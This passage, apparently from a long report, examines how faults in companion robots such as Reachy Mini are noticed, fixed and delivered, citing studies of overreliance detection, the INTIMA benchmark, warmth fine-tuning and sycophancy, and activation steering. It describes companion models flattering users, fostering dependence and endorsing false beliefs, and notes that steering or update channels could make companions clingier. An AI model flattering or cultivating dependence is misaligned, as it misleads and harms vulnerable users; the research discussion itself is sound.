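Hugging Face also runs Reachy Mini's app store, which gives it a second point of control over the robot. Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* reported that the store had around 200 apps at its formal launch, including a receptionist, a cooking assistant and a monitor that alerts people when they get distracted from work. Anyone can add an app, and an AI agent from Hugging Face can write one quickly. The company wants the store to be used by owners without technical skills, who are the most likely to accept whatever character an app comes with.

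Removing an app can do more than removing a model. The robot's newer apps are web apps, which need a server to deliver them. If Hugging Face runs that server and takes an app down, the app should stop working for existing users as well as new ones. A character that begs people to stay could disappear within a day from every robot that used it.

This power is limited because the robot's design is open, so an owner can install an app from elsewhere or write one. An app may also connect to a local model, whose weights stay on the owner's computer after the app is taken down. Still, most owners will probably not rebuild a removed app, and a fix through the store would help them.

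Hugging Face would be exercising the kind of power that Lange objects to, since it could end a companion without asking the person who had come to rely on it. Notice and an explanation would make this easier to accept, except where the app was dangerous.

### The opponents' case

The most direct objection to bans is that they also take away good companions. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told legislators in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that an earlier version of the bill was too broad and would deny children potentially beneficial technology. Moxie, a robot that gave young children lessons in social skills, is a good example of what might be lost. If its maker had stayed in business, California's ban would probably have ended sales there.

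The bill's final text contains no exemption for educational technologies, although the American Academy of Pediatrics in California, which supported the bill, wrote that it would not prohibit them. The bill covers any educational robot that is for play and sustains a relationship, and a robot that teaches social skills to a six-year-old is likely to meet both conditions.

The loss could be greater for adults, because some have few alternatives. A housebound person who talks to a robot every evening may depend on it and still be better off than without it. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3 per cent of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. That figure is based on users' own accounts and doesn't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. But a regulator who counts the harm from companions should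 count such cases too.

California's lawmakers avoided much of this problem by limiting the ban to children's toys and to four years. The limit is reasonable, because young children have other things to play with and cannot judge a flattering companion. A similar ban for adults would be much harder to justify on present evidence.

Opponents also argue that vague rules do harm. The Civil Justice Association of California, which represents businesses on liability issues, complained that an earlier definition of "toy" could cover products that nobody thinks of as toys. The final wording is narrower, but it is still unclear how it applies to kits and homemade robots. A large company can pay a lawyer to interpret the word "include", but Varshil Gandhi, who published plans for a $93 robot, would find that harder and might stop sharing his designs.

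Removing a file from Hugging Face also does not stop a hub in another country from hosting it, and customs officers cannot stop a download as they can a shipment of talking toy bears. Most owners of flattering robots would not look for the file, but people already attached to a particular companion have a strong reason to.

Another weakness of the toy ban is that it mainly stops the sale of hosted toys, which their makers can repair overnight, and leaves the parts for a local companion freely available. A parent in California who can't buy a talking bear in 2027 could buy a $399 desktop robot meant for adults, load an adoring character from a model hub and give it to a nine-year-old. No toymaker could correct that companion. Few parents will go to that much trouble, so the ban should still reduce the number of children with chatbot toys.

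## Whether harm in a private robot is noticed and a fix reaches it

A better model could still reach a desktop robot that a parent has loaded with an adoring character, if somebody published one and the parent installed it. A correction of this kind takes four steps:

1. **Notice:** somebody learns that the robot is behaving harmfully.
2. **Make:** somebody writes a better prompt, trains a better model or changes the app.
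3. **Deliver:** the change reaches the robot.
4. **Verify:** somebody checks that the robot now behaves better.

If any step fails, the robot stays as it was. A company that hosts a model can take all four steps itself. A device maker that updates a local model can make and send a fix, but it hears little of the conversations and needs the owner's consent. An owner who runs her own model has to notice the fault, install the fix and judge the result, usually alone.

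Making the fix is often the easiest step for the owner. Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini Conversation App*, the guide to the robot's main conversation software, explains that each character is a plain text file, which she can rewrite and apply during a conversation. She could add a line asking the robot to disagree with her when she is wrong, but she is only likely to do so if she has noticed that it never disagrees.

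### What a host can see

A host can see how long people talk, at what hours, how often they come back and which replies they rate badly. If it keeps transcripts, it can search them for a particular fault. It can also give half its users a new prompt and compare the two groups. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because some replies were absurd, but a host with these tools could find much subtler faults.

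A company that watched only the average user would miss the few people who show most of the signs of possible overreliance. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance, such as turning to the companion for comfort or letting it decide whether one's feelings were justified. Nearly two-thirds of the conversations contained at least one of these behaviours, but just five conversations contained 61 per cent of the messages that showed any.

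Signs of distress can mislead a host as well. One woman in the study complained that her companion was blaming her when it kept tracing her relationship problems to her own habits. The researchers counted her frustration as a harm, and it may have been one. But a company that treated every upset user as evidence of a fault would make its companion more agreeable.

With a local model, nobody outside the home has any of this information. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini goes fully local* (2026), a guide to running the robot's conversations at home, promises "no data leaving your machine". This privacy is the main attraction for many owners, but it also means that if the robot tells a woman she was right to stop answering her sister's calls, neither Google, which trained the model, nor Pollen Robotics, which sold the robot, will find out. Her sister knows that the calls have stopped, but not what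 the robot said.

Researchers have the same difficulty even with hosted chatbots, because companies rarely share private conversations. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a Carnegie Mellon team is therefore studying court documents from cases of alleged harm. The team is also building simulated users, which are language models that play people with different personalities and hold long conversations with a chatbot. The court documents describe the worst outcomes in detail but contain little about ordinary owners. Simulated users can show how a chatbot's replies change as a relationship develops, but not whether a real person would have become attached.

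### Testing the model instead of reading the conversations

Anyone can download the open-weight model that a private robot runs, test it with the same questions and publish the results, even if nobody can enter the home or read what the robot says there.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built such a test, *INTIMA*, at Hugging Face. They searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for posts containing the word "companion", found 698, and picked 53 that described a personal relationship in detail. They used these to list behaviours such as naming the AI, confiding grief to it and preferring it to people. Three open-weight models then wrote messages in the voice of such users. After some cleaning up, this produced 368 test messages covering 31 behaviours. One message includes the line "I feel like you're the only one who truly understands me".

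The researchers sent each message once to four models: the open-weight Gemma-3 and Phi-4, and the hosted o3-mini and Claude-4. Another model, Qwen-3, graded every reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four of these reinforce companionship:

- agreeing with or validating the user without appropriate nuance;
- claiming or implying human feelings;
- trying to keep the conversation going;
- presenting the AI as better than human company.

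The other four maintain boundaries, for example by suggesting that the user talk to a friend or a professional, or by declining to play a human role.

All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. When told it was the only one who understood the user, Gemma-3 said it was an AI, then added that the message "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)" and that it was grateful for the user too. Encouragingly, the models seldom presented themselves as better than people.

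Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable, but their detailed results are more mixed. On messages about loneliness, grief and mental health, Claude-4 and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more. The models also differed in which subjects they handled well. Claude-4 was the most likely to resist a user's attempts to treat it as a person, but was among the weakest when a user was struggling. A device maker choosing a model for lonely customers would learn more from the results for each subject than from one overall score.

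The test is a limited substitute for watching conversations. It uses standalone messages, whereas flattery may build up over weeks. A high score does not necessarily mean harm, because the test counts a friendly follow-up question as an attempt to keep the user talking. Longer replies were also more likely to show any of the traits, and a talking robot's replies are usually short. The categories can be narrower than they sound. If a robot agrees that the woman's sister never understood her, the grader should mark that as excessive agreement but not as isolation, because the robot has not claimed to be better company than the sister.

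The grades also depend on a single model's judgement. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of how people confide in chatbots, reused the eight traits and two further measures with a panel of three model judges. Each judge gave a different grade in only about 1.57 per cent of cases, compared with the 22 per cent expected if they chose among three grades at random. This is somewhat reassuring, but judges that rate most replies "low" will often agree whether or not their ratings are right, and all three models may grade flattery too leniently.

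A bigger problem for private robots is that Kaffee and colleagues tested models as their developers released them. The robot at home may run a newer or compressed model, with a character prompt and months of notes about its owner. Someone would have to repeat the test on Gemma 4, which Hugging Face now recommends for Reachy Mini, and even that would reveal little about how Gemma 4 behaves when told to play a jealous boyfriend. Benchmark results can be used to warn the public about a model, but only a test in the home can detect the effects of what the owner has added.

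### Detecting overreliance in conversations

INTIMA grades what the model says. Nguyen and colleagues built detectors that look at what the user says, which is where dependence would appear.

Five annotators labelled the 114 conversations, with three to five working on each, and kept the labels that a majority supported. The researchers had removed 41 transcripts that were only storytelling, because a character's emotions may not be the user's own. Of the 12,726 remaining user messages, 9.8 per cent showed at least one of the 14 behaviours. Observable harm was rarer, appearing in 12 conversations, mostly as negative emotions and dependency on the companion. The study can't establish that the overreliance caused the harm.

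The researchers then asked three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, to find the same behaviours. Each behaviour had its own detector. Each model received a definition of the behaviour, the message in question and up to five messages on either side, and answered yes or no. The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags. They combined the two into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and set 0.70 as the main threshold for a satisfactory detector.

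Twelve of the 14 behaviours had a satisfactory detector. The best detector for letting the companion judge one's feelings found 87 per cent of cases and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers tried 24 combinations of model and settings for each behaviour and counted the behaviour as detectable if any one passed. Some behaviours also occurred in very few people. The detector for feeling less alone scored a perfect 1, but only seven messages from four conversations showed that behaviour, so luck may explain much of the score.

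The two failures are important because they involve the clearest signs of emotional dependence. No detector found any case of a user saying that they no longer needed to talk to other people, or of a user struggling to stop using the companion. However, the conversations contained only five cases of one and one of the other, too few for a proper test. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that usage patterns would show compulsive use better than text does. A robot's ordinary software could record hours of use without a language model.

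### How many alarms would be false?

The reported accuracy comes from test sets with one real case for every four other messages. Real cases are much rarer in ordinary conversation, so a much larger share of the alarms an owner receives would be false.

At its best, the detector for emotional dependence (here, a user relying on the companion for comfort or closeness) had a recall of about 78 per cent and a precision of about 79 per cent. Those figures mean it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of messages that did not show dependence. In the full set of conversations, only 178 of the 12,726 messages showed it. If the detector's error rates were the same there, it would correctly flag about 138 messages and wrongly flag about 635, so only 18 per cent of its alarms would be right.

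That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because half of the other messages in the test sets were deliberately difficult. They showed one of the other 13 behaviours, and such messages are less common in practice. If every false alarm came from those messages, there would be only about 108 false alarms, and 56 per cent of all alarms would be correct. The true figure for these conversations is likely between 18 and 56 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues say that precision in real use still needs testing.

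A single alarm is therefore weak evidence. A steady rise in alarms over two months would be stronger evidence, because the detector's false alarms should stay at roughly the same level, while growing dependence would trigger more alarms. The researchers also recommend acting on repeated and combined behaviours instead of isolated messages.

### Could a detector run at home?

Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models on their own machines because the conversations were too intimate to send to an outside company. An owner might want to do the same, but the smallest model the researchers tested has 31 billion weights. Even compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a powerful home computer but not on most laptops. That is roughly eight times the size of a four-billion-weight model that can run the robot's side of the conversation.

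Speed is less of a problem, because a detector can run after the conversation. If the owner says 100 things to the robot in a day, checking each for 14 behaviours means 1,400 questions, and a computer working eight hours overnight would have about 20 seconds for each. Checking the robot's replies before it speaks them would be harder. Hugging Face advises owners to turn off a model's extended reasoning in conversation because the user hears every delay as silence, and a second model checking each reply would add more delay.

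A smaller detector might work well enough, especially if it were trained for this task. Nguyen and colleagues gave their models instructions and examples but did not train them for it. Home detection is a reasonable idea, but there will be little evidence for it until someone tests a small detector on new people's conversations.

### Whom should the detector tell?

The obvious person to alert to possible harm is the one who talks to the robot. She could get a weekly note showing, for example, that she had asked the robot to settle nine disagreements with her family, up from two last month. Only she would see it. She might ignore it, as people ignore the screen-time reports on their phones, but it would give her a sign of trouble that she would otherwise not get from a pleasant robot.

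The software could also respond by itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a user keeps deferring to the companion, it could ask for the user's opinion before giving its own. If the woman wanted to know whether she was right to ignore her sister, the robot would first ask what she thought. Asking does little harm if the alarm was false, but contacting a relative or cutting off access could do real damage. The researchers argue that more serious interventions should require stronger evidence. They would not allow a detector alone to trigger a drastic one, which is clearly right given the false-alarm rates.

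A parent is a sensible person to receive reports about a young child, but an adult's relatives are not, at least without the adult's agreement. If the man in Belgium received reports on when his mother felt most dependent on the robot, he would know when to ask her for money.

A device maker could learn something useful without seeing any conversations. With the owner's consent, the robot could send only the name of the model it runs and a weekly count of alarms. If robots running one model raised alarms twice as often as robots running another, the maker would have a reason to test both, though lonelier people may have chosen the first. Even these reports would need protection, since a company could use them to find its most attached customers and sell them a subscription. Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring can itself become surveillance, especially if a company keeps the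 results as profiles or uses them to increase engagement.

### How Reachy Mini runs at home

Even if somebody notices a fault and makes a fix, the fix still has to replace whatever caused it. Hugging Face's guide of 27 May 2026 shows where each part of a private Reachy Mini is kept.

The owner starts the program llama.cpp with a command that names a compressed version of Gemma 4 on the Hugging Face hub. The first time, the program downloads the model. After that, it loads the copy cached on her computer. She then starts a second program, speech-to-speech, which downloads its own speech models in the same way, and switches the robot's conversation app from Hugging Face's server to her computer. Silero VAD then detects speech, Parakeet transcribes it, Gemma 4 writes the reply and Qwen3-TTS speaks it, all on her computer.

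The conversation app connects these programs to the robot's body. Marafioti says that it handles the microphone, speaker and camera, stops the robot from mistaking its own voice for the user's, and carries out the language model's movement commands.

If Google now released a model that flatters users less, the robot would keep using the cached copy of the old one until the owner changed the model name in her command. If somebody instead replaced the file on the hub under the old name, the robot would receive the new file only if her software checked for changes when it started.

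### What an update replaces

When the owner presses "Update now" in the robot's desktop app, she updates the software that runs the robot but not the language model. The conversation app is separate from both. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes one software environment for the robot's own programs and another for its apps, so an owner can reset the apps without touching the rest. A full reset deletes both environments and downloads them again. Even that should leave Gemma 4 in place, because llama.cpp and its cache are outside both environments. An owner could therefore reinstall everything the robot's maker supplies and still have the same flattering companion.

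An update to the conversation app can provide better built-in characters or remove a feature that starts conversations late at night. It is less likely to fix a character that the owner wrote, because the app's publisher has never seen that character.

A fix to Pollen's conversation app also reaches only people who use that app. Anyone may copy the app and publish an altered version, and Pollen's guide explains how to lock such a copy to one character, which disables the controls for editing the character. An owner who wanted to make a locked character less clingy would have to edit the program or install a different app. *Reachy Mini — Gemini Live Edition*, a copy adapted by someone outside the company, adds lasting memory for each user. If Pollen changed how its own app handled goodbyes, users of this copy would get the change only after its maintainers adopted it.

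Some robots can't receive ordinary updates over the internet. If the software on the wireless version is too old, Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini FAQ* directs the owner to repair it with a separate program on a desktop computer. An owner who hasn't used the robot for a year may have to do this before anything else.

### The hosted option

Reachy Mini's default conversation service is much easier to correct, because Hugging Face can change its model centrally. A newly installed conversation app connects to this service, and Marafioti says owners use that app most. An owner who switches to a local model no longer receives these central changes, but can return to the service by changing one setting.

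Changing the model on the server changes only part of the robot's behaviour, because the character's instructions are still in a file on the owner's side. If the owner has written a character that sulks when she leaves, the new model will receive the same instructions and may follow them more convincingly than the old one.

Hugging Face's guide describes an intermediate case, in which owners rent a server from the company and choose the model that runs on it. The weights are then in a data centre, but they stay the same until the owner picks others, so a fix depends on the owner, as it does when the model runs on a laptop.

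### How many robots would a fix reach?

In an invented example, 1,000 companion robots have the same fault, and a fix works on all of them. The three arrangements affect how that fix is delivered.

| Arrangement | Robots | Share that gets the fix | Fixed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 500 | 100% | 500 | 0 |
| Local model updated by the device maker | 300 | 80% | 240 | 60 |
| Local model run by the owner | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
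| **Total** | **1,000** | **76%** | **760** | **240** |

Independent owners, who run their robots themselves, have only a fifth of these robots but three-quarters of those the fix doesn't reach. If the device makers persuaded all their customers to accept the update, it would reach 60 more robots. It would reach just as many more if the share of independent owners who install it rose from 10 to 40 per cent.

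The example probably has far too many owner-run robots, given how few companions on sale today use local models. If 40 of the 1,000 robots were owner-run instead of 200, the fix would miss only 36 of them. The example also assumes that somebody has already noticed the fault. If the host never notices, all 500 hosted robots stay unfixed, however well fixes can be delivered.

Also, the people who install a fix may not be the ones who need it. The 20 independent owners who update are likely to be those who follow news about models and enjoy trying new ones, rather than those most attached to their current companion.

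The 10 per cent is a guess, because no one seems to have published data on how long people keep old models in their robots. Download counts don't show this, since an owner may use a downloaded model for years or delete it the same day. The only evidence is anecdotal, but it shows that an app's default can put an old model into a new robot. Abuhassan's *Reachy Mini Open Conversation* offers other owners a conversation app that uses Llama 3.2 by default. Meta released that model in 2024, long before Reachy Mini went on sale.

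### Getting more owners to update

Requiring an owner to type a new model name into a command is a poor way to deliver a correction. An optional update channel would help. The owner would agree once to receive corrected models, and the robot's software would then regularly check for and install them. By joining, she would in effect choose to let somebody else maintain her model instead of doing it herself, and she could leave at any time.

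Much of what is needed to deliver a fix already exists. According to Hugging Face's *Building & Publishing Apps*, an owner can choose an app to start whenever the robot wakes up, and the robot will download that app first if it is missing. A model could be delivered in a similar way. A compressed model that fits on a laptop is no larger than many video-game updates, although the biggest models would take a long time to download on a slow connection.

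Turning the correction channel on by default would probably matter more than how it is designed. Seeed Studio says in its set-up guide for Reachy Mini that updating a new robot is "highly recommended", but the owner has to open the settings and do it. If the same screen offered automatic model corrections with the box already ticked, most people would presumably leave it ticked. Those who wanted full control could untick it, and they are also the people best able to look after their own model.

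For owners who decline, the next best option would be a warning inside the software. A developer's notice on a download page reaches few people who already have the file, but a program on the owner's computer could fetch a public list of faulty models once a week and check whether the model in use is on it. The check would run on that computer, so nobody else would learn which companion the owner had. Ordinary program code, rather than the model, should show the warning, because a flattering model might play it down.

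This check belongs in llama.cpp or similar software, which needs the model's name to load it. When the conversation app connects to a local model, it has the address of the program that supplies the replies, but not necessarily the name of the model that program has loaded. An owner who had renamed the file or used somebody's altered version might still get no warning.

A warning also has to be specific. For example, it could report that in tests the model usually took the user's side in family quarrels, and offer a better model that keeps the same character and voice. "This model has known safety issues" would be less useful, because it would worry some people without holding the attention of others.

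### When the update channel is the danger

An update channel that can make a robot's model less flattering can also be used to make it more flattering. A company short of money could make its companions a little needier each month, and an attacker who got into the channel could use a trusted robot to ask lonely people for their bank details. Some owners choose local models precisely so that nobody can change their robot's behaviour this way.

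Digital signatures protect against some harmful updates. The publisher signs each update with a secret key, and the robot's software refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops a stranger from altering an update on its way to the robot, unless the key has been stolen. It doesn't stop a harmful update made by the publisher itself. OpenAI, for example, could have validly signed the flattering version of GPT-4o.

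The safety of app publishing on Reachy Mini depends largely on the security of developers' Hugging Face accounts. A developer logs in, uploads the app and adds a tag, and the app can then appear in the store. The published steps do not include signing the app. If someone took over a popular developer's account, the next person to install the app could get the attacker's version, and a web app could also change for its existing users.

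Someone could also tamper with a robot over the home network. Hugging Face's documentation gives a standard password for logging in to the wireless robot, and its example of installing an app over the network uses no password. This is convenient for hobbyists and classrooms, but a former partner who still knew the Wi-Fi password might be able to change what the robot runs, and the person who talks to it might notice only that it had become more critical of her friends. A companion sold to people who are not hobbyists should require confirmation on the device before it accepts a new app, model or prompt.

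If the robot accepted only files signed by its maker, the owner could no longer install a model of her own. The software could instead let her approve other publishers or sign files herself. It should also describe each change in plain words before installing it, and keep the previous model so that she can go back if an update makes the robot worse. Going back will sometimes restore the flattery that an update removed, but for adults that seems better than being unable to refuse bad updates.

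### Checking that the fix worked

A host can run a benchmark before and after a change, then watch whether real conversations improve. A device maker can run the same benchmark on its new model and, if robots report their software version, see how many have installed it. A version number contains very little information about an owner, so it seems fair to ask for these reports. They would also provide the missing data on how long old models stay in use.

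An owner with a local model can test her robot more faithfully than either company, because she has its actual prompt and memory. She can download the 368 INTIMA messages for free, and at ten seconds a reply, her computer could answer them all in about an hour. Grading the replies is harder. Kaffee and colleagues used a server that cost about $5 an hour, and a small home model may judge flattery poorly. She would also need to use the same grader for the old model and the new one, and ignore small differences, which may be due to chance.

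Few owners will go to this trouble. A simpler check is for the owner to give both versions a dozen things she has really said to the robot, then ask a friend to compare the answers without knowing which version gave them. She needs a friend for this because she may well prefer the more flattering answers. Including a message about her sister could show whether the robot's old notes are still shaping its replies.

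## Whether corrections survive copying and fine-tuning

Even if Google trained the flattery out of Gemma 4, existing compressed copies like the one in Mihai Chiorean's robot would not change. Other people might also fine-tune the corrected model to be more affectionate and unintentionally bring the flattery back.

### How one model becomes thousands

People fine-tune, compress and merge models. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training. Each fine-tuned, compressed or merged version is a separate file, usually on its own page.

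Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 2,556,240 on 3 February 2026. A few months later, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found 2,942,466, including 1,145,805 created in 2025.

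These totals include image and speech models, and hardly anyone uses most of the files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025. The 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads made up fewer than half of the models on the hub but accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

Laufer and colleagues drew family trees of models from the links that people record between a model and its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of them, five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies, came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes. If IBM corrected Granite, somebody would need to remake each of the 18 direct derivatives, and the other 128 could be remade only after their parents.

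Models are often fine-tuned from other fine-tuned models. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 recorded cases of one model being fine-tuned from another, and in about one in five of them (40,922) the parent was itself a fine-tune. A few model families span nearly 40 generations.

### What it takes to pass on a fix

The work needed to pass on a fix depends on how somebody made the derivative.

| Derivative | What has to happen after the original is fixed |
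|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Somebody compresses the new version |
| Adapter | Its maker tests it on the new weights and perhaps retrains it |
| Full fine-tune | Its maker repeats the training, starting from the new version |
| Merge | Its maker repeats the merge, ideally after every flattering parent has a fix |

Compressed copies are the easiest to correct, because a program can make them automatically and a few groups make many of the popular ones. Longpre and colleagues found that compressed models' share of downloads rose from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025. Among models less than a year old, three groups that repackage other people's work accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads, and one of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 per cent. If a group like that promptly replaced its copy of a flattering model with a corrected version, a large share of new users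 would get the corrected one.

Fine-tunes are harder to correct because only their makers have the training examples, and many of those makers no longer maintain their models. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71 per cent of models had fewer than five saved changes, including the original upload.

Researchers are trying to make this step easier. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes a way to train adapters that keep working when the developer updates the underlying model, by relying on the parts of the network that updates change least. It works when the developer has trained the same model further, but not when the developer has started again from scratch, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes how to move an existing fine-tune to a newer version of a model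 without the original training examples. Either method could let a hobbyist move a companion onto a corrected model. However, if the fine-tune taught the companion to flatter, it would still flatter after the move.

### Warnings and licence terms get lost too

A developer who can't replace the derivatives might still want to warn their users. A model's page on the hub normally has a model card, which describes what the model does and where it fails. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. A warning about flattery on Google's card could easily be missing from the card of a companion model that is three generations removed from Google's.

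The hub could use the recorded links between models to send the warning to every descendant, but those records are patchy. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 per cent had at least one important entry missing or wrong. If a hobbyist doesn't name the parent model, their version isn't linked to it and wouldn't get the warning.

Derivatives can also lose the original licence terms. The Gemma licence that Laufer and colleagues examined required people to pass its terms on with any derivative, and it prohibited sexual chatbots. Derivatives that changed licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such prohibition. Hobbyists working at this scale rarely become providers under the EU's AI Act, so they usually have no obligation to test what they publish.

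### What is known about companion versions

No one seems to have published a current count of companion fine-tunes. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) reports an early search by name that found 29 models labelled "NSFW" and 21 labelled "lewd", many of them for erotic role-play. That search would have missed any affectionate companion model with an ordinary name.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models with deliberately removed safeguards, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. Their uses include role-play, general chatbots and hacking tools. About 41 per cent of the files have three to eight billion weights. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so they could also run a desktop robot.

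Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of them, which made 936 files, has since disappeared from the hub, but 10a Labs points out that a model stays available as long as anyone else has repackaged it. A flattering companion model would also stay available if enough people liked it and made copies.

### Training models to be warm

Most people who make a companion want it to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else changes when a model becomes warmer. They used GPT-4o and four open-weight models: Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Mistral Small, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

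The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared the original model with the version trained on two passes through them. For the open-weight models, they trained adapters, as a hobbyist might.

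Next they asked both versions questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions included a remark about the user's feelings or a wrong answer the user believed. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model's reply corrects the user, but the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

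The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the plain questions wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions did worse in every subject, and the gap grew when the user was sad or mistaken.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
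| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, a wrong belief and emotion | 12.1 |

This is worrying for companion robots because people often express sadness and mistaken beliefs to them. The training examples contained no deliberate flattery, so fine-tuning a model to talk like a doting partner would probably have a larger effect, although Ibrahim and colleagues did not test that.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Those versions ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points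 better, so fine-tuning alone had not caused the damage in those models. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar effect to warm fine-tuning, but it was weaker and less consistent.

### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They added a control that the earlier study lacked, a model trained on the same kind of conversations with the replies left unedited. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on the unedited replies, on warm replies, and on replies whose tone suited the subject.

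Training on the untouched replies lowered test scores about as much as training on the warm ones. Llama's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either set. DeepSeek's mathematics score fell from 82 per cent to 55 with the untouched replies and to 59 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test tasks.

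Both studies could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style control only on larger models, which may tolerate fine-tuning better, while Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion weights and about ten times as many conversations. Home robots mostly need small models, so careless fine-tunes of any tone are a concern for their owners.

The newer study is weaker evidence about flattery. In its sycophancy test, a model chooses between an answer that matches the user's views and one that doesn't. The three models chose the matching answer 94 to 96 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning, so making them warmer could hardly raise the rate. The study therefore doesn't refute the earlier finding that warm models are more likely to endorse a user's mistake.

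Shi and colleagues also tried to remove flattery by fine-tuning the same models on 4,803 examples matched to the tests. About 15 per cent of the examples showed a firm reply to a user seeking agreement. Llama's share of non-flattering answers rose from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent, the largest gain in the study, but the model still flattered users about nine times in ten.

### Does an agreeable character flatter more?

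A companion's character can also come from its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested 13 open-weight models of up to 20 billion weights with 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each character answered 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often.

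Yet most models flattered less when playing a character than when acting as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed about 36 per cent of the time as a plain assistant and 5 per cent on average in character, though Gemma 3 1B's rate rose from 37 to 59 per cent. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because the researchers detected agreement largely by matching keywords, and a character such as a pirate or a grumpy professor may agree in words the program doesn't recognise. Still, the result suggests that an owner who wants a less flattering robot could reasonably try giving it a blunter personality.

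### Steering: a correction for anyone with the weights

All the corrections so far start with the developer or with new training, whereas steering starts with whatever model the owner already has. As a model processes text, it represents each word fragment as a list of numbers, called activations, which change from one layer to the next. Steering alters these numbers while the model is running, without changing the model file.

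To find what to change, someone feeds the model flattering and plain replies to the same messages and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector, *v*, is the average activations for the flattering replies minus the average for the plain ones. During use, the robot's software replaces each list of activations, *h*, with *h* − *a* × *v*, where *a* sets the strength of the correction.

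Real lists of activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the flattering replies average (3, 1, 2) and the plain ones average (1, 1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0, 1). A list's flattery score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in *v*. The flattering average scores 8 and the plain average scores 3. Now suppose the robot is about to praise a bad poem, and its activations are (2.5, 0.8, 1.6).

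| Strength *a* | New activations | Flattery score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | (2.5, 0.8, 1.6) | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.8, 1.1) | 4.1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 |
| −0.5 | (3.5, 0.8, 2.1) | 9.1 |

At a strength of 0.5, the robot moves most of the way towards a plain reply. At 1 it overshoots, scoring well below a plain reply, and may become harsh or make odd mistakes. A negative strength (last row) makes the robot more flattering than the flattering examples. A company that wanted clingier toys could reverse the sign of the vector. Researchers have steered companions in both directions to study the effects on their users.

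*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that earlier work controlled sycophancy with purpose-built steering vectors, and tests whether more general ones would also work. These general vectors represent critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, and can be extracted without collecting any examples of flattery. The best of them reduced Gemma's preference for sycophantic answers by 68 per cent of the amount that a purpose-built vector did, and Qwen's by 98 per cent of that amount.

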